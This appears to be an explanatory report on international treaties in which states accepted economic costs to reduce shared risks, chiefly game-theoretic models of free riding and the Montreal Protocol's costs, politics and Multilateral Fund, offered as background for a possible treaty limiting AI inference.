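# Treaties in which states accepted economic costs to reduce a shared risk, and what they suggest about limits on AI inference

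## What do these treaties ask of a state, and why is it tempting to stay out?

An international limit on AI inference would be a treaty under which states agree to run trained AI models less than they otherwise would, because they judge that unrestricted use endangers everyone. AI companies earn most of their revenue by running models, so members would give up something valuable to reduce a shared risk. Governments have made similar exchanges over several decades, agreeing to phase out useful industrial chemicals, limit greenhouse gases, open chemical plants to weapons inspectors and catch fewer fish than they could have sold. Some of these agreements were joined by nearly every state and changed what their members did, while others lost an important member or required very little.

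The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out ultraviolet light. It restricts the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. The paper dates the phase-out of CFCs to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 worldwide.

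Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 to slow climate change. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries joined without limits, and the United States never ratified it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 addresses the same risk differently. Each government writes its own pledge to limit emissions, and the agreement provides for the pledges to be regularly reviewed and renewed. Almost every state joined.

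The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and it requires declarations and inspections at civilian plants that handle chemicals with a possible military use. It has 193 members, but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

Fisheries quotas are set under many agreements, most of them regional, such as the 1966 convention on Atlantic tuna. The risk is the collapse of a fish stock, and the usual remedy is a limit on the total catch, which the members divide among themselves. Membership ranges from two neighbouring states to several dozen.

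### From signature to compliance

States join a treaty in steps. Once negotiators have settled the text, governments sign it, but for most large treaties the signature does not yet bind the state. Signing expresses a willingness to continue and obliges the state, in good faith, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The glossary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which acts as custodian for a number of treaties. A state formally binds itself by ratifying the treaty, usually after its legislature approves. Some states "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead, and latecomers "accede" to it; WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, treats all of these as having the same legal effect as ratification. A state bound by the treaty is a party, and any other state is a non-party, including one that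 signed but took no further step.

A ratified treaty does not bind its parties until it enters into force. The treaty's text sets the condition for this, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. Leaving also takes time. The default is at least a year's notice, but leaving can take much longer. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, and under the agreement's terms the withdrawal could not take effect before November 2020.

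Compliance is a weak test of a treaty, because it means only doing what the treaty requires, whether or not the treaty was the reason. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, by the economist Scott Barrett (2008), notes that the 1992 United Nations climate convention, under which Kyoto and Paris were negotiated, had nearly universal membership and perfect compliance but did not oblige anyone to reduce emissions. A treaty meets Barrett's own standard only if states join, members comply, and what they have promised is a substantial change. Improving one of these tends to make the others harder to achieve. When the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous accounting for the carbon in their forests and soils before they would ratify, so Kyoto gained members but lost some of its effect.

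Cost is as hard to determine as compliance. When a legislature votes on ratification, the cost that matters is the expected one, and ministries, industries and campaigners usually disagree about it. The actual cost emerges later, and even then it is an estimate, because it is measured against business as usual, meaning what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody observes. A ceiling on emissions costs a country nothing if a recession would have brought emissions below it anyway, but a great deal if the economy booms.

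A treaty's cost to a country also differs from its cost to the country's companies. If a treaty bans a product, the manufacturer loses sales, customers pay more for a substitute, and the substitute's maker gains. The national cost is the sum of these effects within the country, plus what the government spends on carrying out the treaty. Barrett noted that under the Montreal Protocol, the companies that made the ozone-destroying chemicals were also best placed to develop and sell the replacements, and the treaty opened a market for the new products while closing the old one. The same ban can therefore cause a national loss and a corporate profit, and if the company has good lobbyists, the government will hear more about the profit.

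### Ten states and one treaty

To see why staying out is tempting, suppose ten identical states each choose whether to cut an activity that endangers all ten. Cutting it costs a state 5, in some unit of national welfare, and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. The 5 is an expected national cost in the sense just described. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use the same two numbers in a laboratory experiment.

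Suppose ten states can each cut an activity that creates a shared risk. Each cut costs the state that makes it 5 and brings every state a benefit of 2. A state that cuts alone therefore loses 3. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and receives 20, a gain of 15, so every state prefers this to a world where none cuts. But whatever the others do, each state is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut, because it saves 5 and forgoes only the 2 that its own cut would have brought it. If the other nine cut and it doesn't, it receives 18 and pays nothing. This is free riding, which means enjoying the reduced risk while leaving others to pay for it.

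Promises made outside any binding treaty have fared roughly as one would expect from these numbers. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged unilaterally to meet that target, and Barrett reports that none did. Global emissions rose 32 per cent through 2004.

A treaty improves matters because its members decide together. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) describes a process with three stages. Each state chooses whether to join, then the members jointly choose whatever is best for them as a group, and finally each outsider chooses for itself. No world police force exists, so the treaty must be self-enforcing. In this theory, that means no single state can gain by changing its decision to be in or out (Barrett calls this individual rationality), and the members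 as a group never have reason to replace their agreement with a different one (collective rationality).

We can find the solution by working backwards. Outsiders never cut, for the reason already given. If a treaty has two members and both cut, each receives 4 and pays 5, so they would do better not to cut. If it has three members and all cut, each receives 6 and pays 5, for a gain of 1. A treaty therefore needs at least three members before it leads to any cuts.

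If one of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing to cut, so they would stop, and the leaver would end up with 0 instead of 1. Each member therefore stays. In a treaty of four, each member gains 3, but a member that leaves receives 6 and pays nothing, because the other three still gain by cutting and so carry on. Each member therefore has a reason to leave, and the same is true in every treaty larger than three.

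| Members, all of which cut | Gain to each member | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (the other two stop) |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |

A stable treaty has as many members as the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by the benefit it brings each state. Here 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, so the treaty has three members, and it would still have three if there were fifty states or two hundred. The seven outsiders gain 6 each, while the members gain 1 each. If the states decide in sequence, the early ones have the advantage, because the first seven can refuse and the last three then sign, seeing that nobody else is left to do it.

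The ten could write a harsher treaty under which all the others stop cutting if anyone leaves, but that threat would be hard to carry out. It would keep everyone in if it were certain to be enforced, because a leaver would get nothing. But after one departure, the remaining nine still gain 13 each by cutting. They would have to give up that gain to punish the leaver, and they can meet again and decide not to.

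Repeated dealings between states don't help much either. Game theorists proved long ago that any number of patient players can sustain cooperation if a single lapse ends it for good, but the players would want to cancel this punishment too. Barrett examined a milder rule, under which the offender must make amends by cutting alone for a period while the others pause. In a world of ten states, each of the nine punishing states receives 2 from the offender's lone cut, but would receive 15 if they all forgave the offence and returned straight to full cooperation. The offender knows they would forgive. In a world of three states, punishing brings 2 and forgiving brings 1, so the threat is credible, and three is again the largest number of states that can sustain cooperation.

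The theory also implies that a treaty attracts wide membership easily when there is little to gain from it. If the cost of a cut rises from 5 to 19, the rule gives a treaty of all ten states, since 19 divided by 2 is 9.5. Each member then gains 20 minus 19, which is 1, so the treaty is worth 10 in total. By comparison, the treaty of three at a cost of 5 was worth 45 to the world, and full cooperation at that cost would have been worth 150. In one of Barrett's examples, a cut costs 149 and benefits each state by 1; a treaty of 150 states then holds, and each again gains 1. A long list of parties is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has achieved much, which bears on the dispute among political scientists over whether good compliance reflects real sacrifice.

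Barrett's result is a benchmark that not every treaty fits. The Montreal Protocol has nearly universal membership and large benefits. To see what made it different, we can change the example in three ways, one at a time.

### A cheaper way to do without

A substitute is another product or method that gives the same service without the risk. Suppose engineers find one that lowers the cost of a cut from 5 to 1.5. A state that cuts alone now pays 1.5 and gets back 2, so it gains 0.5 even if no other state cuts. No state has a reason to free ride, because it would save 1.5 and lose 2. All ten states therefore cut voluntarily, and each is better off by 18.5.

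Barrett argued that banning ozone-depleting chemicals would benefit each industrial country so much, relative to the cost, that it would have wanted a ban even if no other country imposed one. On this view, the treaty mattered mainly because it made the ban attractive to poorer countries and kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

A somewhat cheaper substitute can leave fewer states making cuts. If it lowers the cost only to 3, a state acting alone still loses 1, and by Barrett's rule the stable treaty shrinks from three members to two, because two are now enough to make cutting worthwhile. The world then gains 34 instead of 45. This result depends on the all-or-nothing choice in the example and shouldn't be given too much weight, but it does show that the cost has to fall below the benefit a state gets from its own cut, not just closer to it.

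We also can't assume that the substitute existed before the negotiations. In the 2008 article, Barrett described the purpose of Montreal's targets as technological transformation, and added that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. If companies develop the alternative because they expect a ban, the low cost is partly a result of the treaty.

### Paying a state to join

In the next example, the cost stays at 5, but states can offer one another side payments. A side payment is money, technology, extra time or some other favour given to a state so that it will join or comply. The three members of the existing treaty approach a fourth state.

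That state currently receives 6 and pays nothing. If it also cut, it would receive 8 and pay 5, leaving 3, so it will want at least 3 in compensation. The three members would each gain 2 from its cut, so together they would pay at most 6. Any sum between 3 and 6 makes all four better off, and the other six states gain as well. At 4.5, for instance, each member contributes 1.5 and ends up with 1.5 instead of 1, while the newcomer ends up with 7.5 instead of 6.

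The extra cut costs the world 5 however the states share it, so the payment does not add to the total. It does raise the bill for the states that pay, and a legislature that has already accepted the cost of its own cut must now vote money for another state's. The newcomer also ends up far better off than the states that were willing from the beginning. Such payments have been used in practice, since rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs under the amended Montreal Protocol, though whether they were decisive there is a separate question.

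### Closing the door on outsiders

Some international agreements hold together quite well without any of these devices. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an electoral battleground, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. Barrett uses the episode to show how trade differs from cutting emissions. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so an injured country can retaliate against the offender alone, whereas a state that stops cutting emissions to punish an offender harms everybody.

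Treaty-makers can gain this advantage with a trade restriction against non-parties, a rule that parties may not trade certain goods with states outside the treaty. In a version of the example with trade, every pair of states trades and each of the two gains 1, so a state that trades with all nine others gains 9. The treaty's members cut the activity and stop trading with outsiders, who continue to trade among themselves.

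The cut still means a net loss of 3 for a state that joins, but joining also affects which trading partners it keeps. It keeps only the partners inside the treaty if it joins, and only those outside if it stays out. With six others inside and three outside, joining leaves it with three more partners than staying out, which exactly offsets the loss of 3. With more than six inside, the state is better off joining.

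| Other states already in the treaty | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 24 | 18 |

The tipping point is six members, and the treaty unravels if it has fewer. Once membership passes six, every remaining outsider wants to join, and when all ten states are members no trade is lost, because there is nobody left to exclude. Both outcomes are stable, and the numbers alone don't determine whether states reach the good one. A state that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not would expect four or five members and would stay out. This holds generally in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, because the tipping point is always more than half of the other states when outsiders can retaliate with a ban of their own.

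The ban can also make things worse. If only three states join and stop trading with the other seven, each of the three gains 1 from the cuts and 2 from trade with its fellow members, for a total of 3. If they had made the same cuts but kept trading with everyone, each would have had 10. The ban also works only if trade is valuable enough. If each state gained less than a third of a unit from each partner, losing all nine partners would hurt it less than the net cost of a cut, and no ban would persuade it to join.

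A clause on entry into force can remove most of the danger. Suppose the treaty, including its trade ban, takes effect only when a seventh state ratifies it. A state can then ratify early without risk, because it has no obligations until six others have also ratified, and once seven have, the remaining three gain by joining. Montreal combined a trade ban with a minimum number of ratifications. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that Montreal's trade restriction caused early ratifications to prompt later ones, as one would expect if there was a tipping point.

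Their own evidence comes from a laboratory experiment. German undergraduates played for money in groups of five, with a cost of 5, a benefit of 2 and, in one version, a trade gain of 1 for each member of a pair. The link between trade and cutting worked only if at least four of the five cooperated. When any single player could impose the link by voting for it, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the link required four votes, and bound those who had voted for it to cut, groups were slower to adopt it, but three-quarters eventually did and then coordinated well. Across the groups in which one player could impose the link, including those that played for larger trade gains, 15 of 18 breakdowns were never repaired. The percentages do not transfer to diplomacy, because five students with equal stakes are very different from two hundred governments. The comparison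 between the two voting rules is more informative, because the games were otherwise alike except for the commitment that came with the vote.

A trade ban also reduces leakage, the move of a restricted activity to places the restriction does not reach, as when factories close in member states and open in a non-member. If half of what three members cut reappeared among the seven outsiders, each member would receive a benefit of 3 instead of 6, still bear a cost of 5, and so lose 2 by cutting. Leakage can thus destroy even the small treaty that free riding allows. A ban on importing the restricted goods from non-parties removes much of the reason to move. It also gives members their own reason to enforce the ban, which makes the threat more credible.

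### What the example leaves out

Real states are unequal, which can make cooperation easier or harder. If one of the ten gains 6 from every cut, because it is large or especially exposed, it will cut even if no other state does, for a net gain of 1. It will also be willing to pay any other state up to 6 for a cut that state would make for a little over 3. A single rich and worried state could therefore pay all nine others to cut and still gain overall. But a state that gains nothing from cuts will want at least 5 before it makes one. This is partly why climate change is a harder problem than ozone depletion, which Barrett observed harms every country, while gradual warming would benefit some. A model with identical states can predict how many will sign but not which ones, and which states sign an actual treaty may matter more than how many do.

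The example also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. On that assumption, Barrett concluded that a treaty able to stop its members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, because the worst that the other members can credibly do to a cheat is what they would do if it left. The argument fails if members can cheat in secret. In the treaty of three, a member that leaves openly ends up with 0, because the others stop cutting. A member that stays and only pretends to cut receives 4 from the efforts of the other two until it is found out, compared with the 1 it would get by being honest. Meanwhile, the two honest members lose 1 each. How serious this problem is depends on the activity. It is easier to hide a stockpile of nerve agent or a catch landed at night than to hide whether a large chemical works has closed.

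Payments can also give members a reason to leave, which the example of the fourth state leaves out by treating the three paying members as fixed. Suppose the three pay all seven outsiders 3 each, the least that will induce them to cut. All ten states now cut. Each paying member contributes 7 and finishes with 8, while each paid state finishes with 18. If one paying member leaves and asks for the same payment, the remaining two can still fund the whole scheme at 12 each. They would each keep a gain of 3, which is better for them than letting the scheme collapse, and the member that left would finish with 18 instead of 8. States that foresee this may hold back from the start, or exaggerate their reluctance, in the hope of being paid.

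## What did giving up CFCs cost, and why did the United States push for it?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people. CFCs are cheap to make, non-toxic, non-flammable and chemically stable, and industry kept finding new uses for them after General Motors found in 1929 that they carry heat well. They were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to cool cars and buildings, clean electronic parts and sterilise hospital equipment. Halons, a related group of chemicals, were used to put out fires. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American industry used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987. American companies sold a little over $500 million worth a year, but goods and services worth $28 billion a year involved CFCs, and $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them.

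In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down, so it drifts up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits it and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, destroying ozone molecules one after another without being used up. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

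### Spray cans first

Americans gave up the least necessary use of CFCs before any treaty existed. In 1974 American production of the two main CFCs peaked at 376 million kilograms, and 56 per cent of it went into aerosol sprays. Shoppers then heard about the Molina and Rowland paper and cut their demand for sprays by more than half. Makers of pump bottles and hydrocarbon sprays advertised that their products contained no CFCs. In 1978 federal regulators banned CFCs from all but essential sprays.

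The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that the ban cut aerosol production by nearly 95 per cent at little cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports a fall of the same size in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), a study of the costs and benefits of carrying out the Montreal Protocol, but attributes the first move away from CFCs to worried consumers and the companies that wanted their business. Whatever the cause, the cut was cheap because alternatives were already on sale and spray cans matter little to daily life.

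The other uses kept growing. By the mid-1980s, world production of the two main CFCs was rising again and had reached 703 million kilograms, not far below its 1974 peak of 812 million. In 1983 the United States began to press other countries for an aerosol ban like its own. This would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they had already made the change, and the burden would have fallen mainly on Europe.

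### How EPA reached its figures

EPA compared several sets of restrictions with business as usual. In the version closest to the treaty, participating countries would halve their CFC use by 1998 and freeze their halon use. EPA estimated that this would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the cost would be the same, but the benefits would fall to $1,373 billion. These figures are in 1985 dollars and cover costs up to 2075 and benefits to Americans born before that year.

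Avoided deaths from skin cancer account for 96 per cent of the treaty's benefit. EPA assumed that without controls the use of CFCs would grow by about 4 per cent a year until 2000 and then 2.5 per cent a year until 2050, and that half the ozone layer would be gone by the end of the century. In that case, ozone loss would kill 3.74 million Americans born before 2075. The treaty would reduce that number to 90,000. EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million and increased that value by about 1.5 per cent a year, in line with incomes.

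Most of these deaths lie far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of future costs and benefits. The $3 million value of an avoided death grows to about $11.5 million by 2075. Discounted back to 1985, that is worth about $1.9 million at EPA's rate of 2 per cent a year, but only about $60,000 at 6 per cent. Discounting reduces the costs much less, because they begin at once.

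| Discount rate | Value of US deaths avoided by the treaty ($ billion) | US cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43,214 | 60 |
| 1% | 10,908 | 35 |
| 2% (EPA's choice) | 3,440 | 21 |
| 6% | 54 | 5 |

The benefit at 6 per cent is less than a sixtieth of EPA's main estimate, but still about eleven times the cost. If a life is also valued at $2 million, the lowest figure EPA tried, the benefit is $36 billion and the cost is still $5 billion.

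American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the damage to the ozone layer. Sunstein reports that by 2050 the layer would have lost 15.7 per cent without controls, 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100 the losses would have been 50, 49 and 1.2 per cent. (EPA's model capped the loss at 50 per cent, which makes the comparison for 2100 less reliable.) For Americans born after 2075, EPA valued the treaty at $680 billion and unilateral action at $53 billion.

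The estimates have more serious weaknesses than the discount rate. EPA counted deaths as if people would sunbathe as much as before while the ozone layer thinned. Its baseline also assumed that world CFC use would grow for six decades as the damage mounted, although shoppers had changed their habits within a few years of a single scientific paper. If governments and consumers would have reacted without the treaty, fewer of the lives saved and less of the cost should be attributed to it. The forecasts of deaths also varied widely. In the spring of 1987 White House economists estimated that a 50 per cent cut would save about 1.07 million American lives; by December EPA's head, Lee Thomas, was predicting 3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. None of these revisions comes close to closing the gap of more than a hundred to one between benefits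 and costs.

### The argument inside the White House

EPA published its well-known figures too late to have persuaded the United States to sign. Its preliminary analysis came out in December 1987, three months after the Montreal conference, and the final one in August 1988. By then the Senate had approved the treaty unanimously, on 14 March 1988, and President Reagan had signed the ratification on 5 April.

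A shorter calculation came in time, four months before Montreal. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memorandum from the President's Council of Economic Advisers, Thomas Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would save 992,900 lives, worth $1,328 billion, and cost no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. He estimated that a further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. He thought this cut was justified too, but by a much smaller margin, and his draft left it until after a further review of the science and the costs.

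Within the administration, the budget office was sceptical of strict controls and EPA favoured them. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the cabinet-level body that had to settle the matter, defined the goal as a policy whose benefits exceeded its costs, and called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". The Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a set of talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, admitted to early doubts and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. It said the economists had changed their minds because the health risks were substantial and the cost of control was "relatively small".

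Sunstein concludes that the United States acted out of self-interest, as its officials perceived it. The argument is persuasive for 1987, although he acknowledges that most of the Americans whom the treaty would save had not been born. A government that cared only about living voters would have seen a much smaller benefit. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that officials knew the cost-benefit calculations rested on an ethical choice about how to treat later generations. Once they chose to treat the generations alike, any reasonable comparison favoured regulation.

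### DuPont, ICI and the substitutes

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs, and it disputed the science at first. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone was "purely speculative", and the industry ran a public relations campaign to discredit the idea. Under public and regulatory pressure, the major American producers also began looking for substitutes in the 1970s.

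In 1986 DuPont changed sides and supported an international freeze. That October it announced that, with the right incentives, large quantities of substitutes for the main CFCs could be on sale within five years. The discovery of a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, published in 1985, had by then made regulation much more likely. Sunstein considers the company's motives unclear but suggests several: DuPont worried about its reputation, CFCs earned it little profit, and it probably expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. It also insisted that as many countries as possible take part, to prevent leakage.

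Producers also stood to gain from the restrictions themselves. EPA judged that the simplest way to carry out the treaty was to give each producer a quota. Quotas raise a chemical's price by making it scarce, and producers keep the increase. EPA estimated that consumers would pay producers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000 as a result. Its estimates of the real cost to the country over the same period, in labour, materials and equipment, ranged from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion. The agency worried that producers might hold back substitutes to prolong the high prices, and it considered a fee to remove that incentive.

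Britain's largest CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had influence with the government. CFC exports earned Britain foreign exchange, and European companies, which had overtaken the Americans in CFCs after the aerosol ban, wanted to keep their lead. The British government publicly opposed controls and helped keep the European Community waiting for more evidence. In the final negotiations the Americans asked for a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans for a freeze, and they settled on a 50 per cent cut. By 1990 ICI had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

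Britain's conduct fits Sunstein's explanation poorly. Ozone loss threatens light-skinned people most, so Britons also had much to gain from a ban, yet their government resisted one for as long as ICI did. Sunstein suggests that European governments may have misjudged their own interests, but it is at least as likely that they listened to their chemical companies. In the United States, the health benefits, public opinion and, from 1986, the largest producer all favoured a treaty, so it is hard to tell which of them led the government to push for one.

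Whether substitutes came first and made the treaty cheap, or companies developed them because they expected a treaty, depends on the use. For spray cans they clearly came first, because pumps and hydrocarbon propellants were on sale before the ban. For other uses the evidence favours the second account. Industry uniformly maintained that no economically viable alternatives existed, and DuPont's October 1986 promise of substitutes in five years was conditional on incentives. Nearly a year after the Montreal conference, EPA was still calculating what would happen if the new chemicals arrived a year or two late. But DuPont could hardly have made that promise without a good idea of what the products would be. European officials suspected that American producers had developed them in secret, though Sunstein cites no proof. It seems most likely that chemists knew roughly what to make, but nobody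 would build the factories while CFCs remained cheap and legal.

Governments tightened the treaty as substitutes became available, which fits this reading. The 1987 treaty gave them until 1998 to make a 50 per cent cut. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to the end of 1995. The rules also let companies choose the cheapest cuts, because the limit applied to a weighted total of five CFCs rather than to each one.

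### What the phase-out cost in the end

Later spending cannot directly confirm or refute EPA's $21 billion estimate, because governments replaced the policy it covered with a stricter and faster one. EPA also estimated that the same 50 per cent cut would cost $40 billion if industry adopted the new methods slowly, and that an 80 per cent cut would cost between $22 billion and $62 billion. By those estimates, a complete phase-out in 1995 should have cost considerably more.

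Critics at the time expected this. Before the deadline, Lieberman argued in *The High Cost of Cool* that Americans had accepted the phase-out "in near total ignorance" of what it would do to them. He wrote the paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation. He concentrated on refrigeration and air-conditioning, where the owners of existing machines would have to pay. That focus was reasonable, since a family that had bought a CFC air conditioner gained nothing from DuPont's new products.

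The OECD cites a set of American case studies in which many industries gave up CFCs sooner than forecast, at lower cost or with greater environmental benefit. *The Montreal Protocol and the Green Economy* (2012), published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), finds that the new products seldom cost consumers more, that some became cheaper because they were more efficient, and that overall employment did not fall, although some small firms closed. But UNEP sponsored the treaty and was assessing its own success, and case studies tend to come from companies with a success to report. The forecasts probably did overstate the costs, but it is uncertain by how much.

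The usual estimate of the worldwide cost is $235 billion. It comes from Environment Canada's *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997* (1997), which compared the treaty with a future in which consumption kept growing at its historical rate. The estimate covers 1987 to 2060, or a little over $3 billion a year, and most of it was still a forecast when the study appeared. The study also estimated that the treaty would avoid $459 billion in damage to fisheries, agriculture and materials, and 333,500 deaths from skin cancer worldwide. That is fewer than a tenth of the deaths that EPA expected the treaty to prevent in the United States alone. Much of the difference must come from the dates, because EPA followed people born before 2075 to the end of their lives and projected the worst ozone losses for late in the century. Even without a monetary value for the lives saved, the benefits in the Canadian study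 are nearly twice the costs.

### Cuts before the treaty took effect

If giving up CFCs was in a country's own interest, some countries should have started before they had to. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested this in a 1997 paper, *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*. Sunstein reports that they found many nations had reduced their emissions before the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, and by more than it would require.

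Cuts made between the signing in 1987 and the start of the obligations in 1989 do not show whether the treaty mainly recorded what states were willing to do anyway or whether companies saw the treaty coming and prepared for it. Sunstein himself raises the second possibility, and notes that the negotiations spread information about the danger and the substitutes.

The American aerosol cuts are clearer evidence because they came before international negotiations had begun. They show that a country will act alone when the substitute is cheap. But the United States did not move ahead of the treaty in the same way on the remaining uses, and EPA had to raise its forecasts because production in 1986 and 1987 grew faster than it had expected. The treaty measured its required cuts from 1986, so the earlier aerosol cuts did not count toward them, and the country still had to halve its use in refrigeration,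 foams and solvents. Sunstein therefore goes too far when he writes that the United States had essentially complied in advance.

### How much the United States gave up

EPA's $21 billion comes to about $90 for each American alive in the mid-1980s, or $170 if industry had adapted slowly. The $21 billion covers the whole period to 2075, and it is less than the value of the goods and services that involved CFCs in a single year. EPA estimated that the benefit to the United States from its own cuts was 65 times their cost. The United States was like the state in the ten-state example whose substitute is so cheap that it gains by cutting even if no other state does.

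The Council of Economic Advisers nevertheless advised against acting alone. It told Reagan that controls "forced on us by Congress or the courts" would hurt American consumers and make American industry less competitive, while other producers got a free ride. Such controls were a real possibility, because a 1977 law required EPA to regulate any substance it judged likely to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. For American companies, the realistic alternative to a treaty may well have been domestic rules that their foreign rivals escaped. A treaty imposed similar limits on those rivals and, by EPA's estimate, raised the benefit to the United States by another $2,200 billion at no extra cost.

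Giving up CFCs was not a large sacrifice for the United States. It was expensive for some owners of old equipment and inconvenient for many manufacturers, but the officials who decided on it expected the benefits to the country to far exceed the costs, and the substitutes gave the largest American CFC producer a new market.

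## How were reluctant states brought into the ozone treaty, and did they keep to it?

The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if poorer countries made no cuts, but those countries could eventually have undone much of the benefit. In June 1990 the treaty's 60 parties accounted for more than 90 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). About a hundred members of the United Nations had not joined, including China and India, which had over a third of the world's people. Most people in those two countries did not yet own a refrigerator. If the two countries had reached the treaty's ceiling for developing countries, 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year, their roughly two billion people would have used about 600 million kilograms a year,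 not far below world production of the two main CFCs in the mid-1980s.

### Extra time

The 1987 treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay each cut by ten years and increase their use up to that limit in the meantime. Of the 198 parties, 147 now belong to this group, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023), a World Bank working paper. A delay makes a ban cheaper because factories can run their old machines until they wear out, and by then manufacturers in richer countries have developed the substitutes and brought down their price.

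As the parties tightened the treaty, they set firm dates for developing countries. These countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, cut it to 15 per cent of an agreed earlier level by 2007, and end it in 2010.

Extra time alone did not satisfy poorer countries. One delegate in London said the CFC quota had already forced their country to turn investors away, and objected that poor countries were being held to a level 70 per cent below that of rich ones. Others wanted help to buy the new technology, which a few foreign companies controlled. One delegation said that protecting the environment should not become a chance for those companies to make "exorbitant profits".

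### The Multilateral Fund

The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying with the treaty. The parties committed in its founding text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, to meet "all agreed incremental costs" on top of existing aid. Some delegations wanted contributions based on each country's 1986 CFC use, but the parties chose the scale the United Nations uses to charge its members, which depends mainly on income. An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the Fund. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a financial question, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

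An incremental cost is spending that a country or factory would not have faced without the treaty. For example, a hypothetical refrigerator factory spends $750,000 to replace its foam-making machines. The Fund excludes $150,000 of this because it buys extra capacity, which the treaty does not require. The new chemicals cost $100,000 a year more than CFCs, and the Fund counts such running costs only for a limited period, here one year. It then subtracts the $50,000 that the new machines save on electricity that year. The grant is $600,000 plus $100,000 minus $50,000, or $650,000. If a company from a rich country owned a third of the factory, the Fund would reduce the grant by a third.

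Each of these steps can be disputed, because the owner has an interest in calling an improvement necessary and the contributors have an interest in denying it. The Fund also pays for closures, where the loss is the income from a plant that could have kept running. In 1999 its executive committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out their CFC production.

Sources give different figures for the Fund's first budget because the budget grew. The Multilateral Fund lists $160 million for 1991–1993. In June 1991 the parties welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the total to $200 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). By December 1992, after India had also joined, another minister referred to a fund of $240 million (Hansard, 1992).

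The Fund's budgets from 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion. Governments paid in less than this, because a budget can include money left over from the previous one. Even the full sum is under 3 per cent of Environment Canada's estimate of the treaty's worldwide cost, though the two figures cover different periods and are in different years' dollars.

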